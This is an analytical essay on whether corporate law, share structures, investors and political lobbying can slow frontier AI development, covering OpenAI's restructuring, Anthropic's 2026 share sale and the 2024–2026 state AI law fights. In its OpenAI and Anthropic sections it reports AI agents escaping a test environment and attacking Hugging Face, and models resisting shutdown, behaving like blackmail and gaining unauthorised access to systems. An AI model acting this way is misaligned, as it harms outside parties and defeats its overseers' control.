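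The foundation's safety and security committee can require the company to reduce risks, even by halting the release of a model. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. The foundation must also approve any change to the company's mission and any sale of its material assets, and it must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control.

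This is the closest any frontier developer has come to a legal duty to slow down, but it has two large gaps. First, OpenAI has not said publicly what counts as a safety and security decision. Stopping the release of a dangerous model clearly counts, but spending less on making models more capable might not. Second, directors who sincerely believe that humanity will be safer if OpenAI builds AGI first can consider only the mission and still race ahead.

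### How the commitments held up

The lawyers behind Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign against the restructuring, reviewed the 20 commitments in September 2026.

| Their assessment | Commitments | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | The foundation keeps its power to appoint directors |
| Presumed compliant, with little public evidence | 8 | Company leaders meet the attorneys general regularly |
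| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Considering only the mission in safety decisions |
| Uncertain or not yet due | 3 | Publishing an annual report on progress towards the mission |

There is some evidence that Kolter's committee can delay a model. He testified in May 2026 that it had formally asked for a delay twice and had caused other delays by requesting more information, and that nobody at the company had resisted. OpenAI has not published the dates, reasons or length of these delays, but they were probably short, since models usually follow one another within months.

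The strongest evidence against OpenAI's compliance comes from an incident that July. AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped the isolated environment meant to contain them, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that it did not need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, which OpenAI repaired before resuming the tests three days later. OpenAI took a week to notice that its own models were behind the attack. Nobody outside the company knows whether the safety committee had heard about the earlier warnings.

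Not For Private Gain treats this as a sign that OpenAI may have broken its duty to consider only the mission. It may be, but carelessness can lead to bad decisions as easily as greed can. The duty governs what directors consider when they make a decision, and outsiders can rarely prove what that was. The duty also doesn't help if a warning never reaches the directors. The campaign's more practical complaint is that the committee is made up of part-time directors and appears to have no staff of its own to oversee the company.

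OpenAI met one outstanding commitment on 9 September, when it announced that Paul Christiano would become the second director to serve only on the foundation's board. Christiano once led OpenAI's research on aligning AI with human intentions and has worked for the US government testing advanced models. The OpenAI Foundation says he also joined the safety committee.

The other nine of the foundation's 11 directors still sit on the company's board, which critics object to in the *OpenAI Report Card*. The same people must oversee the company for the foundation and run it for shareholders. Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo also personally owned shares in Cerebras, a chip maker, when OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with it.

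### The foundation's voting shares

The foundation owns only about a quarter of the company, so the other shareholders could outvote it if every share carried a vote on directors. A special class of stock, Class N, prevents this by giving the foundation the sole power to appoint the company's directors and a power to remove them. Anthropic also separates control from ownership, through a trust that elects directors.

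OpenAI filed confidentially in June 2026 to sell shares to the public, which made Class N relevant to future investors. Aguilar and Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status*, note that the foundation could sell its entire 26% stake and still control the board. They belong to a coalition of nonprofits and labour groups that wants the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American share sales, to make OpenAI explain this risk. They argue that the foundation must put its mission above the share price, and that ordinary investors will bear the loss when the two conflict.

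The foundation could still halt a model if it sold its shares in OpenAI, which is an advantage for anyone hoping it will slow the company down when necessary. Its stake is now worth close to $200 billion, so a decision that cut OpenAI's value by 10% would cost it nearly $20 billion that it could otherwise give to medical research or other causes. Without the shares, it would not lose money by halting a model, though it would still depend on OpenAI for information and staff.

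Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the foundation's powers will survive a public offering. The written commitments help because the foundation would have to consent to any amendment that reduced its rights and notify the attorneys general. But the foundation's directors could consent, and nearly all of them also run the company that wants to raise money through the offering.

### Musk's attempt to undo it

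Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI, gave it $38 million and left its board in 2018. That year he had proposed taking control of it, either by holding a majority stake in a for-profit company or by merging it into his car company, Tesla, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*. In 2023 he founded a competitor, xAI. He sued OpenAI in August 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of "stealing a charity". He sought to remove Altman and reverse the conversion to a for-profit business.

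The trial in Oakland, California, lasted three weeks. On 18 May 2026 a jury of nine took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The Free Press Journal explains that the time limit was three years for breach of a charitable trust, which ruled out harms from before August 2021, and two years for unjust enrichment, which ruled out harms from before August 2022. The jury's verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims.

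Musk said he would appeal. Gonzalez Rogers said that substantial evidence supported the jury's finding and that she had been prepared to dismiss the case on the spot, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). Appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact, so Musk's chances look poor. Nobody has ruled on whether OpenAI betrayed its charitable purpose, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman fight heads to appeal with core claims untested*.

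A victory for Musk could have disrupted OpenAI for years, but it would have been weak evidence that charity law can slow AI in general, because the main beneficiary might have been xAI. OpenAI's lawyer called the suit an attempt to sabotage a competitor. The attorneys general are a more credible check than Musk because they have no competing business and can enforce the 2025 commitments directly. California's attorney general is investigating OpenAI, including its handling of the Hugging Face incident.

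### What the legal brakes have delayed

| | OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Motive | A mission that could justify slowing down; in 2023, the board's stated reason was Altman's lack of candour |
| Means | Dismissing the chief executive; since 2025, also a committee that can halt a model's release |
| Length of delay | None visible from the 2023 dismissal, which lasted five days (17–21 November); two formal delays of models, of unknown length |
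| What ended it | In 2023, the staff's threat to leave for Microsoft; for the model delays, unknown |

The crisis did not interrupt OpenAI's products. The company released a voice version of ChatGPT to free users on the same Tuesday that the board gave in. The 2025 committee has a better record than the 2023 board, perhaps because it asks for less. Delaying one model for testing gives employees little reason to resign and competitors little time to get ahead. A delay long enough to matter for a Singularity would give employees more reason to resign and competitors more time, and no committee at OpenAI has publicly asked for such a delay yet.

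Goertzel assumed that a corporation's goals stay fixed on shareholder value. Company law allowed OpenAI's founders to choose a different goal, but the company then needed investors' money. It gave investors better terms in 2019, when it created the for-profit arm, and again in 2025, when it removed the cap on their returns. Competition affected OpenAI through the cost of computing and how easily its researchers could leave, well before any customer had to choose between its products and a rival's.

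## Anthropic's share sale and what investors will pay for

Goertzel's argument depends on a Singularity being bad for shareholder value. Investors had a chance to act on that premise in November 2026, when Anthropic, which former OpenAI researchers founded in 2021, first sold shares to the public. They bought $81.3 billion of shares after the company told them that it meant to use its AI to build better AI and that advanced AI might endanger humanity.

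### What Anthropic told investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must publish a prospectus describing its business and risks. Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October. Risks take up 93 of the 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts the risk section at about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta, Facebook's owner.

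The length of Anthropic's list of dangers is weak evidence of what the company believes. Companies list every danger they can think of, partly because shareholders find it harder to sue over a danger they were warned about. The list from Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, was 50,400 words long.

Anthropic also words its gravest warning carefully, presenting it as a concern that people inside and outside the company have raised. The concern is that sufficiently advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without appropriate safeguards (DMNews, *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”*, 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, complains that Anthropic mentions this danger only briefly and in the passive voice, and otherwise tries to sound like a normal company.

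Anthropic says more directly that its models have already tried to resist shutdown and behaved in ways resembling blackmail. Four of them gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, although Mills notes that Anthropic found no evidence that they were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

The prospectus is also a sales document. Anthropic predicts that AI will change every sector of the economy more than industrialisation or electricity did, which would make it transformative AI, according to KJZZ's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026). The only figure reported alongside this prediction is much more modest. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that Anthropic cites an estimate of $22.5 trillion for AI's total economic impact through 2031, which it calls probably too low. World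 output was $118 trillion last year, so the estimate is about 3% of output over six years.

Neither CBS News nor Mills mentions any warning that money might lose its meaning, but OpenAI gave its investors one. In the agreement they signed to invest in its for-profit arm, OpenAI advised them to think of the investment "in the spirit of a donation", because it might be hard to know what role money would play after AGI. They kept investing anyway. No other developer is known to have put Goertzel's premise to its investors so plainly.

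### Self-improvement as a business plan

Writing in thezvi, Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Goertzel's readers made this competition argument in 2012, and it now appears in a document for which a company is legally responsible.

Anthropic lists the same plan among its risks. A model that helps build its successor could pass on flaws that are "difficult to detect or remediate", according to the filing quoted by CBS News, and new models could arrive too quickly for the company to test them properly. David Hsu, a Wharton School professor, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race while acknowledging that capability could outpace safety.

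It would be expensive for Anthropic to slow down on its own. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. It also cites an Epoch AI estimate that open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by only about four months. If Anthropic released nothing for four months and the makers of open models kept up their pace, Anthropic's customers could get a model about as good for much less. Anthropic acknowledges that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" that don't adopt similar ones.

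Safety research also competes with new models for money, researchers and computing power. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, which describes a September draft of the prospectus, reports that Anthropic considered the returns on its safety spending unclear. In a sample week in July, the company used 6% of its research computing for safety.

According to thezvi, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but will slow development only if the whole industry does. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, called for an industry-wide slowdown in September. When he rang the stock exchange's opening bell on 19 November, he promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that Anthropic's systems were safe. These positions are compatible because Anthropic can hold back one model until it passes its tests and still develop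 the next as fast as its rivals do. But keeping the promise becomes costly once testing takes longer than a competitor's whole release cycle.

Anthropic could afford a short pause. By 10 November it had signed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Only $70.7 billion of that falls due in the year to September 2027. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in June and expected another $84.6 billion from selling shares. Together, these would cover that year's payments three times over. A pause of several years would be harder to afford, because many of the payments are due whether or not Anthropic uses the computers.

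### Who could order a slowdown

Amodei and his managers run Anthropic day to day, so they could slow its research without asking shareholders. The board could also order a slowdown, or replace a chief executive who refused one. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors, like OpenAI's, may legally put safety ahead of profit.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and removes a majority of Anthropic's directors. It has no financial stake in the company, and it is supposed to have five trustees who are independent experts in fields such as AI safety and national security. According to the business ethics professor Ewan Kingston, the trust's appointees became a majority of the board on 14 April 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

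The seven founders jointly own Founder LLC, which holds a single Class F share. That share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, however many other shares Anthropic issues. Each founder has one vote on how to use the share, so any four can decide, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Members of the public buy Class A shares, which together carry the other 49.9%. Google and Amazon hold non-voting shares.

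In June, Fortune (2026) described a "kill switch" that would let a supermajority of Anthropic's investors end the trust arrangement. According to thezvi, the structure in the prospectus also lets the founders overrule the trust if the employees side with them. A board that ordered a slowdown against the founders' wishes could therefore end up much like OpenAI's in 2023, when the staff sided with Sam Altman. If the founders themselves wanted to slow down, other voters could not easily stop them.

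Anthropic's founders would lose money if the share price fell. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists between 241 million and 245 million Class A shares for each founder. At the closing price on the first day of trading, the seven founders' holdings were worth about $165 billion, or roughly 13% of the company. They have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, so most of any loss would fall on the charities. The founders' votes do not depend on how many shares they own, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, so they could accept a lower share price without losing control.

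| | Founders and managers | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Ordinary shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive to slow down | Safety, weighed against $165 billion of shares | Anthropic's public purpose | Fear of a catastrophe or of the end of money |
| Means | Running the company; 50.1% of general votes | Choosing most of the directors | Selling their shares |
| Delay since the listing | None known | None known | None known |
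| What ended it | No delay to end | No delay to end | No delay to end |

Anthropic warned buyers that its leaders might make decisions that conflict with shareholders' "short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The Class F share will eventually expire, but Mowshowitz expects that to happen well after the date by which Anthropic anticipates a Singularity.

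### What buyers paid

On 10 November Anthropic proposed a price of $70 to $78 a share. Strong demand let it charge $83, and the sale of 980 million shares raised $81.3 billion, according to DMNews. Existing shareholders sold some of those shares and kept the proceeds. Broadcom, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were among the partners due to buy another $26 billion of shares privately.

On 19 November, the first day of trading, Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, 17% above the offer price. If the share count was close to that in the 10 November filing, the closing price valued the company at about $1.27 trillion. That was more than the $965 billion valuation in its last private funding round in May, but well below the $2 trillion people had talked of in August.

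Investors paid more than Anthropic first asked for shares that gave them almost no control over a company that plans to attempt recursive self-improvement. Any concern they had that a Singularity would be bad for shareholders did not stop them from buying.

### Why a doomed share can still be a good buy

Investors could agree with Goertzel about the end of money and still buy shares. Suppose a share costs 100 and has three possible outcomes: AI is an ordinary success, AI brings an enormous boom, or money loses its meaning and the share is worth nothing. The alternative is a bond that also costs 100 and repays 110, as long as money still buys things.

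| Outcome | Probability | Share | Bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary success | 60% | 150 | 110 |
| Enormous boom | 20% | 500 | 110 |
| Money loses its meaning | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 190 | 88 |

The share is worth 190 on average, far more than the bond. The third outcome doesn't affect the choice between them, because both are worth nothing if it happens. If the chance of that outcome were 90%, the averages would fall to about 24 and 11, and the share would still be worth more than twice as much. Mowshowitz makes the same point about Anthropic's securities in thezvi, writing that its shares and bonds "perform identically" if AI kills everyone.

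An investor who refuses to buy doesn't make the third outcome less likely either, because somebody else buys the share and the research goes ahead.

The calculation changes if shareholders can act together. Suppose that if every developer slowed down, investors would lose a tenth of each payout, but the chance of the third outcome would fall from 20% to 5%, with the relative odds of the other two unchanged. If only one developer slowed down, its investors would lose the same tenth and the chance would stay at 20%, because the other developers would carry on.

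| | Chance that money keeps its meaning | Average value of a share |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone races | 80% | 190 |
| One developer slows down | 80% | 171 |
| Every developer slows down | 95% | 203 |

Shareholders as a group would gain from a joint slowdown, and at these odds they should accept one that cost them up to about 16% of their payouts. But the shareholders of any single company would lose if it slowed down first. The figure of 171 is generous, because a company that slowed down alone would also lose customers. This is the difficulty with Goertzel's premise about joint action, and Anthropic's share structure makes it worse, because even if every public shareholder agreed on a slowdown, they would have only 49.9% of the vote.

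The example also treats a worthless share as a loss to the shareholder, but whether it is one depends on why money lost its meaning. If AI made everything abundant, a former shareholder would live very well without shares and would have no reason to want a delay. If AI killed everyone, the loss would be far greater than the price of a share. Only a corporation that cared only about shareholder value, as Goertzel imagines, would regard the two outcomes as equally bad. Human shareholders have much more reason to fear extinction, and in that case they would want a slowdown in order to survive.

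### What interest rates reveal

If the prospect of money ending doesn't affect the choice between shares and bonds, comparing their prices can't show whether investors expect it. But that prospect does affect the choice between saving and spending. At the 20% chance in the example, the bond is worth 88 on average, so its buyer would do better to spend the 100 now. To attract savers, the borrower would have to promise 125 instead of 110. Widespread fear that money will lose its meaning should therefore push up interest rates.

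Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish work this out for AI in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. Their starting point is a standard formula for the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation:

*r = ρ + δ + g/σ*

Here *ρ* is how impatient people are, *δ* is the yearly chance of extinction, *g* is the growth they expect in their consumption, and *σ* is how willing they are to move spending from one year to another. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer soon or to die soon, so both beliefs raise *r*. *δ* can instead be the yearly chance that money comes to an end, since that would also make savings useless.

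If *ρ* is 1%, *σ* is 1 and people expect growth of 2%, the real rate is 3%. A 20% chance over ten years that savings become useless adds just over two percentage points to that rate. Without that risk, expected growth of 30% a year, a common benchmark for explosive growth, would raise the rate to 31%.

Real yields on long-term American government bonds were below 2% in early 2023, when the three economists first published their argument. They concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI, good or bad, for decades. The formula is too simple to predict the exact level of interest rates, but yields that low were hard to reconcile with any of these beliefs. The economists also found that long-term real rates tended to be higher where forecasters expected faster growth, so the link has some empirical support.

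This evidence is nearly four years old, and a higher rate today would be harder to interpret because AI companies are borrowing heavily to build data centres, which pushes rates up even if lenders expect nothing unusual. Bond buyers could also be wrong. An investor who expected an early Singularity could borrow at a low fixed rate and spend the money, but few people can borrow enough to move a market as large as the one for government debt.

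Share prices are even harder to interpret, because faster growth raises both future profits and the interest rate investors use to discount them. If dividends grow at the same rate as the economy, a share is worth the next dividend divided by *r − g*, the interest rate minus the growth rate. With the figures above and no risk of extinction, *r − g* is 1% whether growth is 2% or 30%, so a share is worth 100 times the next dividend either way. An AI company's shares should rise only if investors expect its profits to grow faster than the economy or have some other reason to want the shares.

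### AI shares as insurance

The economist Andrew Chen suggests in *Hedging the AI Singularity* (2025) that investors might pay more for AI shares than the average payout justifies, because the shares could act as insurance. A Singularity might enrich the owners of AI while most households lose their income. AI shares would then pay out when their owners most needed the money, as fire insurance does, and people pay more for insurance than they expect to get back.

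In the earlier example, suppose the boom puts investors out of work, so each unit of money is worth twice as much to them as it otherwise would be. The 500 then counts as 1,000, and the share's average value to them rises from 190 to 290. They would pay more for the share because it pays off in the boom, even though they dread the boom itself.

On this account, an investor can believe that a Singularity would be bad for nearly everyone and buy AI shares for that very reason. Investors who fear a Singularity therefore help fund the companies trying to bring one about, which is the reverse of Goertzel's argument. Most of the $84.6 billion that Anthropic expected to receive will help pay for computing. But the shares work as insurance only if money and property rights survive and the gains go to public shareholders. Chen's model shows how demand for such insurance could raise share prices, but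 it does not measure how much of any company's price comes from that demand.

### Buyers who expect an ordinary boom

Most buyers may not have been thinking about a Singularity. Anthropic could be worth its price without changing the world any more than Google did. The shares of large, profitable companies often cost about 25 times their yearly earnings. At that ratio, Anthropic would have to earn about $51 billion a year to justify a value of $1.27 trillion. That is a lot for a company with $35 billion of revenue in the past twelve months, but Google took in more than that from search advertising in a single quarter.

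Expectations before the sale also changed with ordinary business news. Yeni Şafak links the fall in Anthropic's expected valuation to a drop in quarterly revenue growth, from 145% in the second quarter to 45% in the third. In the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research said the more immediate question about misbehaving models was whether they would stop the company from growing.

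If most buyers think this way, they won't organise to prevent the end of money, because they haven't considered it. In that case, the listing doesn't test Goertzel's narrower claim, which applies only to people who expect money to become obsolete. It does suggest he was too optimistic about corporate foresight, since Anthropic told investors that it was pursuing recursive self-improvement and that AI would change the economy more than industrialisation had, and they still seem to have treated it as a fast-growing software company.

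The founders' choices are better evidence than the buyers', because the founders have thought about these questions for years and have the votes to act on their conclusions. Whatever they expect to happen to money, they have chosen to attempt recursive self-improvement, and they have told shareholders that the company will fall behind if the attempt fails.

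## Corporate money in the making of AI law, 2024 to 2026

Anthropic's founders can slow only their own company, but a law can slow every developer in a country. In the American fights over AI law between 2024 and 2026, the biggest known spenders were people who build AI or invest in it. They disagreed about how much to regulate AI, but neither side was trying to stop it.

### Two centuries of lobbying against new technologies

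Comin and Hobijn (2009), in *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion*, tested whether lobbying slows the spread of inventions, using records of 20 technologies, from steamships to mobile phones, in 23 countries over two centuries. Nobody knows how much the owners of sailing ships spent on fighting steamships, so Comin and Hobijn looked for the effects of lobbying instead of measuring it directly.

An earlier draft, Comin and Hobijn (2006), sets out the reasoning. The producer of an old technology offers lawmakers money to load the new one with costly regulations. Passing them costs the lawmakers *S* in trouble with the courts and other institutions, and may also cost them their jobs. If two more terms in office are worth *b* each, and the regulations cut the chance of serving them to *β*, the lawmakers expect to lose *2b(1 − β)*. The producer will pay no more than *Π*, the profit it would keep during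 the delay. Lawmakers therefore put up the barrier only when

*Π ≥ S + 2b(1 − β)*.

The barrier also has to work. If the new technology is far better than the old one, customers will buy it despite the regulations, and the old producer gains nothing by paying for them.

Weak courts, military rule, a lack of democracy and an unconstrained legislature all make such deals easier. These conditions should therefore slow a technology with a close predecessor, such as the steamship, which in 1893 was only about 20% faster than the best sailing ships. They should matter much less for a technology without one, such as the telegraph, which cut the time needed to send a page from Chicago to New York from ten days to five minutes. Comin and Hobijn found this pattern for all four institutions. In the draft, the estimated effect of lobbying equalled about half of the variation in how far technologies with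 close predecessors had spread.

One of the economists' examples is China, where boat owners and officials who profited from canal traffic fought the railways. At the end of the nineteenth century, China had 829 km of track, while Portugal, about a hundredth of its size, had almost three times as much. China was also poorer and fought several wars in those years, so the statistical comparison is better evidence than the example. But in that comparison, the economists attribute any extra effect that institutions have on technologies with close predecessors to lobbying, and they had to judge for themselves which technologies had close predecessors. In one test using only changes within countries over time, the effects of democracy and military rule fell by about half and were no longer statistically clear.

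Comin and Hobijn classed industrial robots as a technology without a close predecessor because robots were so much more productive than the manual labour they replaced. Transformative AI would presumably belong in the same group, so lobbying against it would probably fail. Lobbying is more likely to succeed while an AI product is only slightly better than the lawyer or translator it competes with.

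In an older version of the study, Comin and Hobijn (2005) point out that the producers of an old technology can lobby before there is a new industry to oppose them. The industries threatened by AI lack this advantage, because AI developers already had billions of dollars when lawmakers began writing rules for them.

### California's SB 1047

In February 2024 State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill on AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have to write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down completely (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2024). The developer would also have to take reasonable care to prevent severe harm, such as mass casualties or more than $500 million of property damage (Fortune, 2024).

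Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz also opposed it, according to Michigan Public (2024). More than 130 start-up founders and Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, signed a letter against it, according to The Markup (2024). In its letter to Wiener, OpenAI (2024) warned that the bill would "slow the pace of innovation" and asked for federal rules instead. This objection suggests that OpenAI did not want to delay AI.

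Elon Musk, whose company xAI would have had to comply, supported SB 1047 but called it a "tough call". Anthropic (2024) gave it partial support, telling Governor Gavin Newsom that the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs but that it was not certain of this. Although it was the large developer most supportive of the bill, Anthropic had helped to weaken it by asking for amendments, many of which the legislature accepted. The accepted amendments removed a proposed state agency for frontier models and greatly narrowed the state's power to act before a model had done any harm, which was the part of the bill most able to delay a model. Anthropic still objected that the attorney general could seek a court order before any harm occurred.

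The state Assembly passed the final version by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The companies had failed to persuade either house, but Governor Newsom stopped the bill by vetoing it on 29 September.

It is hard to tell how much their lobbying influenced him. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He objected that the bill covered only the largest models and ignored whether anyone was using them for something risky. Technology trade groups made a similar complaint in NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), that the bill "regulates model development instead of misuse". But Newsom rejected OpenAI's main argument, writing that a California-only approach might well be justified if Congress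 did not act.

### Attempts to override the states

The technology industry's next aim was a federal law that would override state laws on AI. In 2025 Republicans in Congress put a ten-year ban on state AI laws into a budget bill. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, did much to defeat the ban, according to AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026). A second attempt to attach an override to an unrelated bill also failed, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption of State AI*.

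President Trump then tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025 he ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and he barred states with "onerous" laws from some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a law under which states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development" (Los Angeles Times, *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation*, 2026).

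The companies had more success in Colorado. xAI and the Justice Department sued over the state's 2024 AI law, and Colorado replaced it in May 2026 before any court had ruled. The suits may not have been the only reason for the change. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes a privacy group's complaint that the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law even though the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, had asked him to veto it.

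CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, including $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions, but it leaves little doubt that the group wants AI to spread faster, which is useful evidence of what its members want.

In June 2026 House members Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft bill that would have frozen state rules on AI development for three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). In return, the largest developers would have had to publish safety plans and hire independent auditors every six months, with fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. Trahan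 announced in November that the bill would let states keep any law stronger than the federal one, which would defeat much of the industry's purpose.

After more than a year of effort, and with the president's support, the companies still had no statute overriding state AI laws. Their prospects have since worsened. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

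### The 2026 midterm elections

Leading the Future began in August 2025 as a super PAC, a group that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) explains that the group copied the cryptocurrency industry's 2024 method of raising a very large sum, spending it against candidates who wanted regulation, and supporting friendly ones in both parties. Its main donors included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. An opposing group, Public First, wanted stricter rules. Its affiliate, Public First Action, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

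The figures below are from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules | Stricter rules |
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates who won | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
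| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Leading the Future's higher success rate is misleading, because many of its candidates held safe seats. Only 5% of AI groups' direct spending went to contested general-election races, according to an Intercept analysis summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Leading the Future also sent more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, which makes its spending harder to trace.

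Bores wrote New York's AI law as a state legislator, then ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in Manhattan. He lost in June, although Public First had spent nearly twice as much as its rival. His defeat may have frightened other politicians, but it also angered OpenAI's staff, whose objections led Brockman to withdraw a planned donation of $25 million. He had given the same amount earlier in the year. Employees had also forced OpenAI's board to back down in 2023, that time on Altman's behalf.

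Leading the Future's largest bet in the general election failed. Two committees linked to the group spent $4.8 million backing Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina who lost in a state Trump had carried by 18 points, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. In Florida, the group spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship but endorsed state AI rules that its donors opposed.

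Public First helped elect Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, to the House of Representatives. It also helped Manny Rutinel, who co-wrote Colorado's original AI law. They will still find it hard to pass a national law. A spokesman for Leading the Future pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, four more than the Democrats have, and that the president could veto it.

### What the state laws require

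Three states now have laws aimed at frontier developers. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) describes the first two below, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes the third.

| Law | In force | What large developers must do |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers |
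| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Meet similar duties and, from 2028, pay for an independent audit every year |

None of these duties requires a developer to get permission before it trains or releases a model, and the laws leave out the most forceful part of SB 1047, the power to stop a developer in advance. They could still cause short delays, for example if an auditor found a serious fault and the company chose to fix it before release. They could also make a stricter law easier to write later, since regulators would know much more about what goes on inside the companies.

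The penalties are small for companies of this size. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, and Anthropic's revenue averaged about that much every 15 minutes over the past year.

These laws also do little to protect large developers from smaller competitors, which is the danger Frey sees in regulation. New York's duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a start-up is exempt until its revenue passes that threshold.

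### The industries that AI threatens

Publishing, film and professional services are among the industries with the most to lose from AI. Many people in Hollywood supported SB 1047, according to Digital Trends. But publishers and studios focused mainly on copyright suits, which most of them used to obtain payment.

None of these industries is among the main named donors to either of the two large campaign groups. *NDTV Profit* describes both groups as promoters of AI that rely largely on technology money. A third group, Guardrails Alliance, is more critical of AI. It spent over $1 million, about 2% of what Leading the Future spent, against two candidates, both of whom lost. A full comparison would have to include ordinary lobbying, which is difficult because a publisher's or law firm's lobbying budget covers many subjects besides AI.

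Comin and Hobijn's theory suggests one reason for this imbalance. Producers can afford to buy political protection when a few of them share large profits. Much of the work that AI may replace is spread across thousands of firms and millions of employees, each of whom would rather let others pay for the campaign.

Voters were more hostile to AI than most companies were. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds said AI would do society more harm than good. Many voters in 2026 wanted politicians to restrain AI, whereas Comin and Hobijn assumed that voters would punish politicians who obstructed a new technology. Jedlička, who expected corporations to press ahead with AI while the public revolted, comes closer to describing this election than Goertzel does.

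### Whether companies could turn their money against AI

On the simplest reading of this record, corporate money mostly speeds AI up. Most large developers fought SB 1047, their trade groups lobbied to override the states, and Leading the Future tried to keep advocates of regulation out of Congress. Public First, on the other side, spent slightly more than Leading the Future on the midterms. But its largest known donor is racing to build better AI, and the state laws its allies have won require disclosure and audits without requiring developers to slow down.

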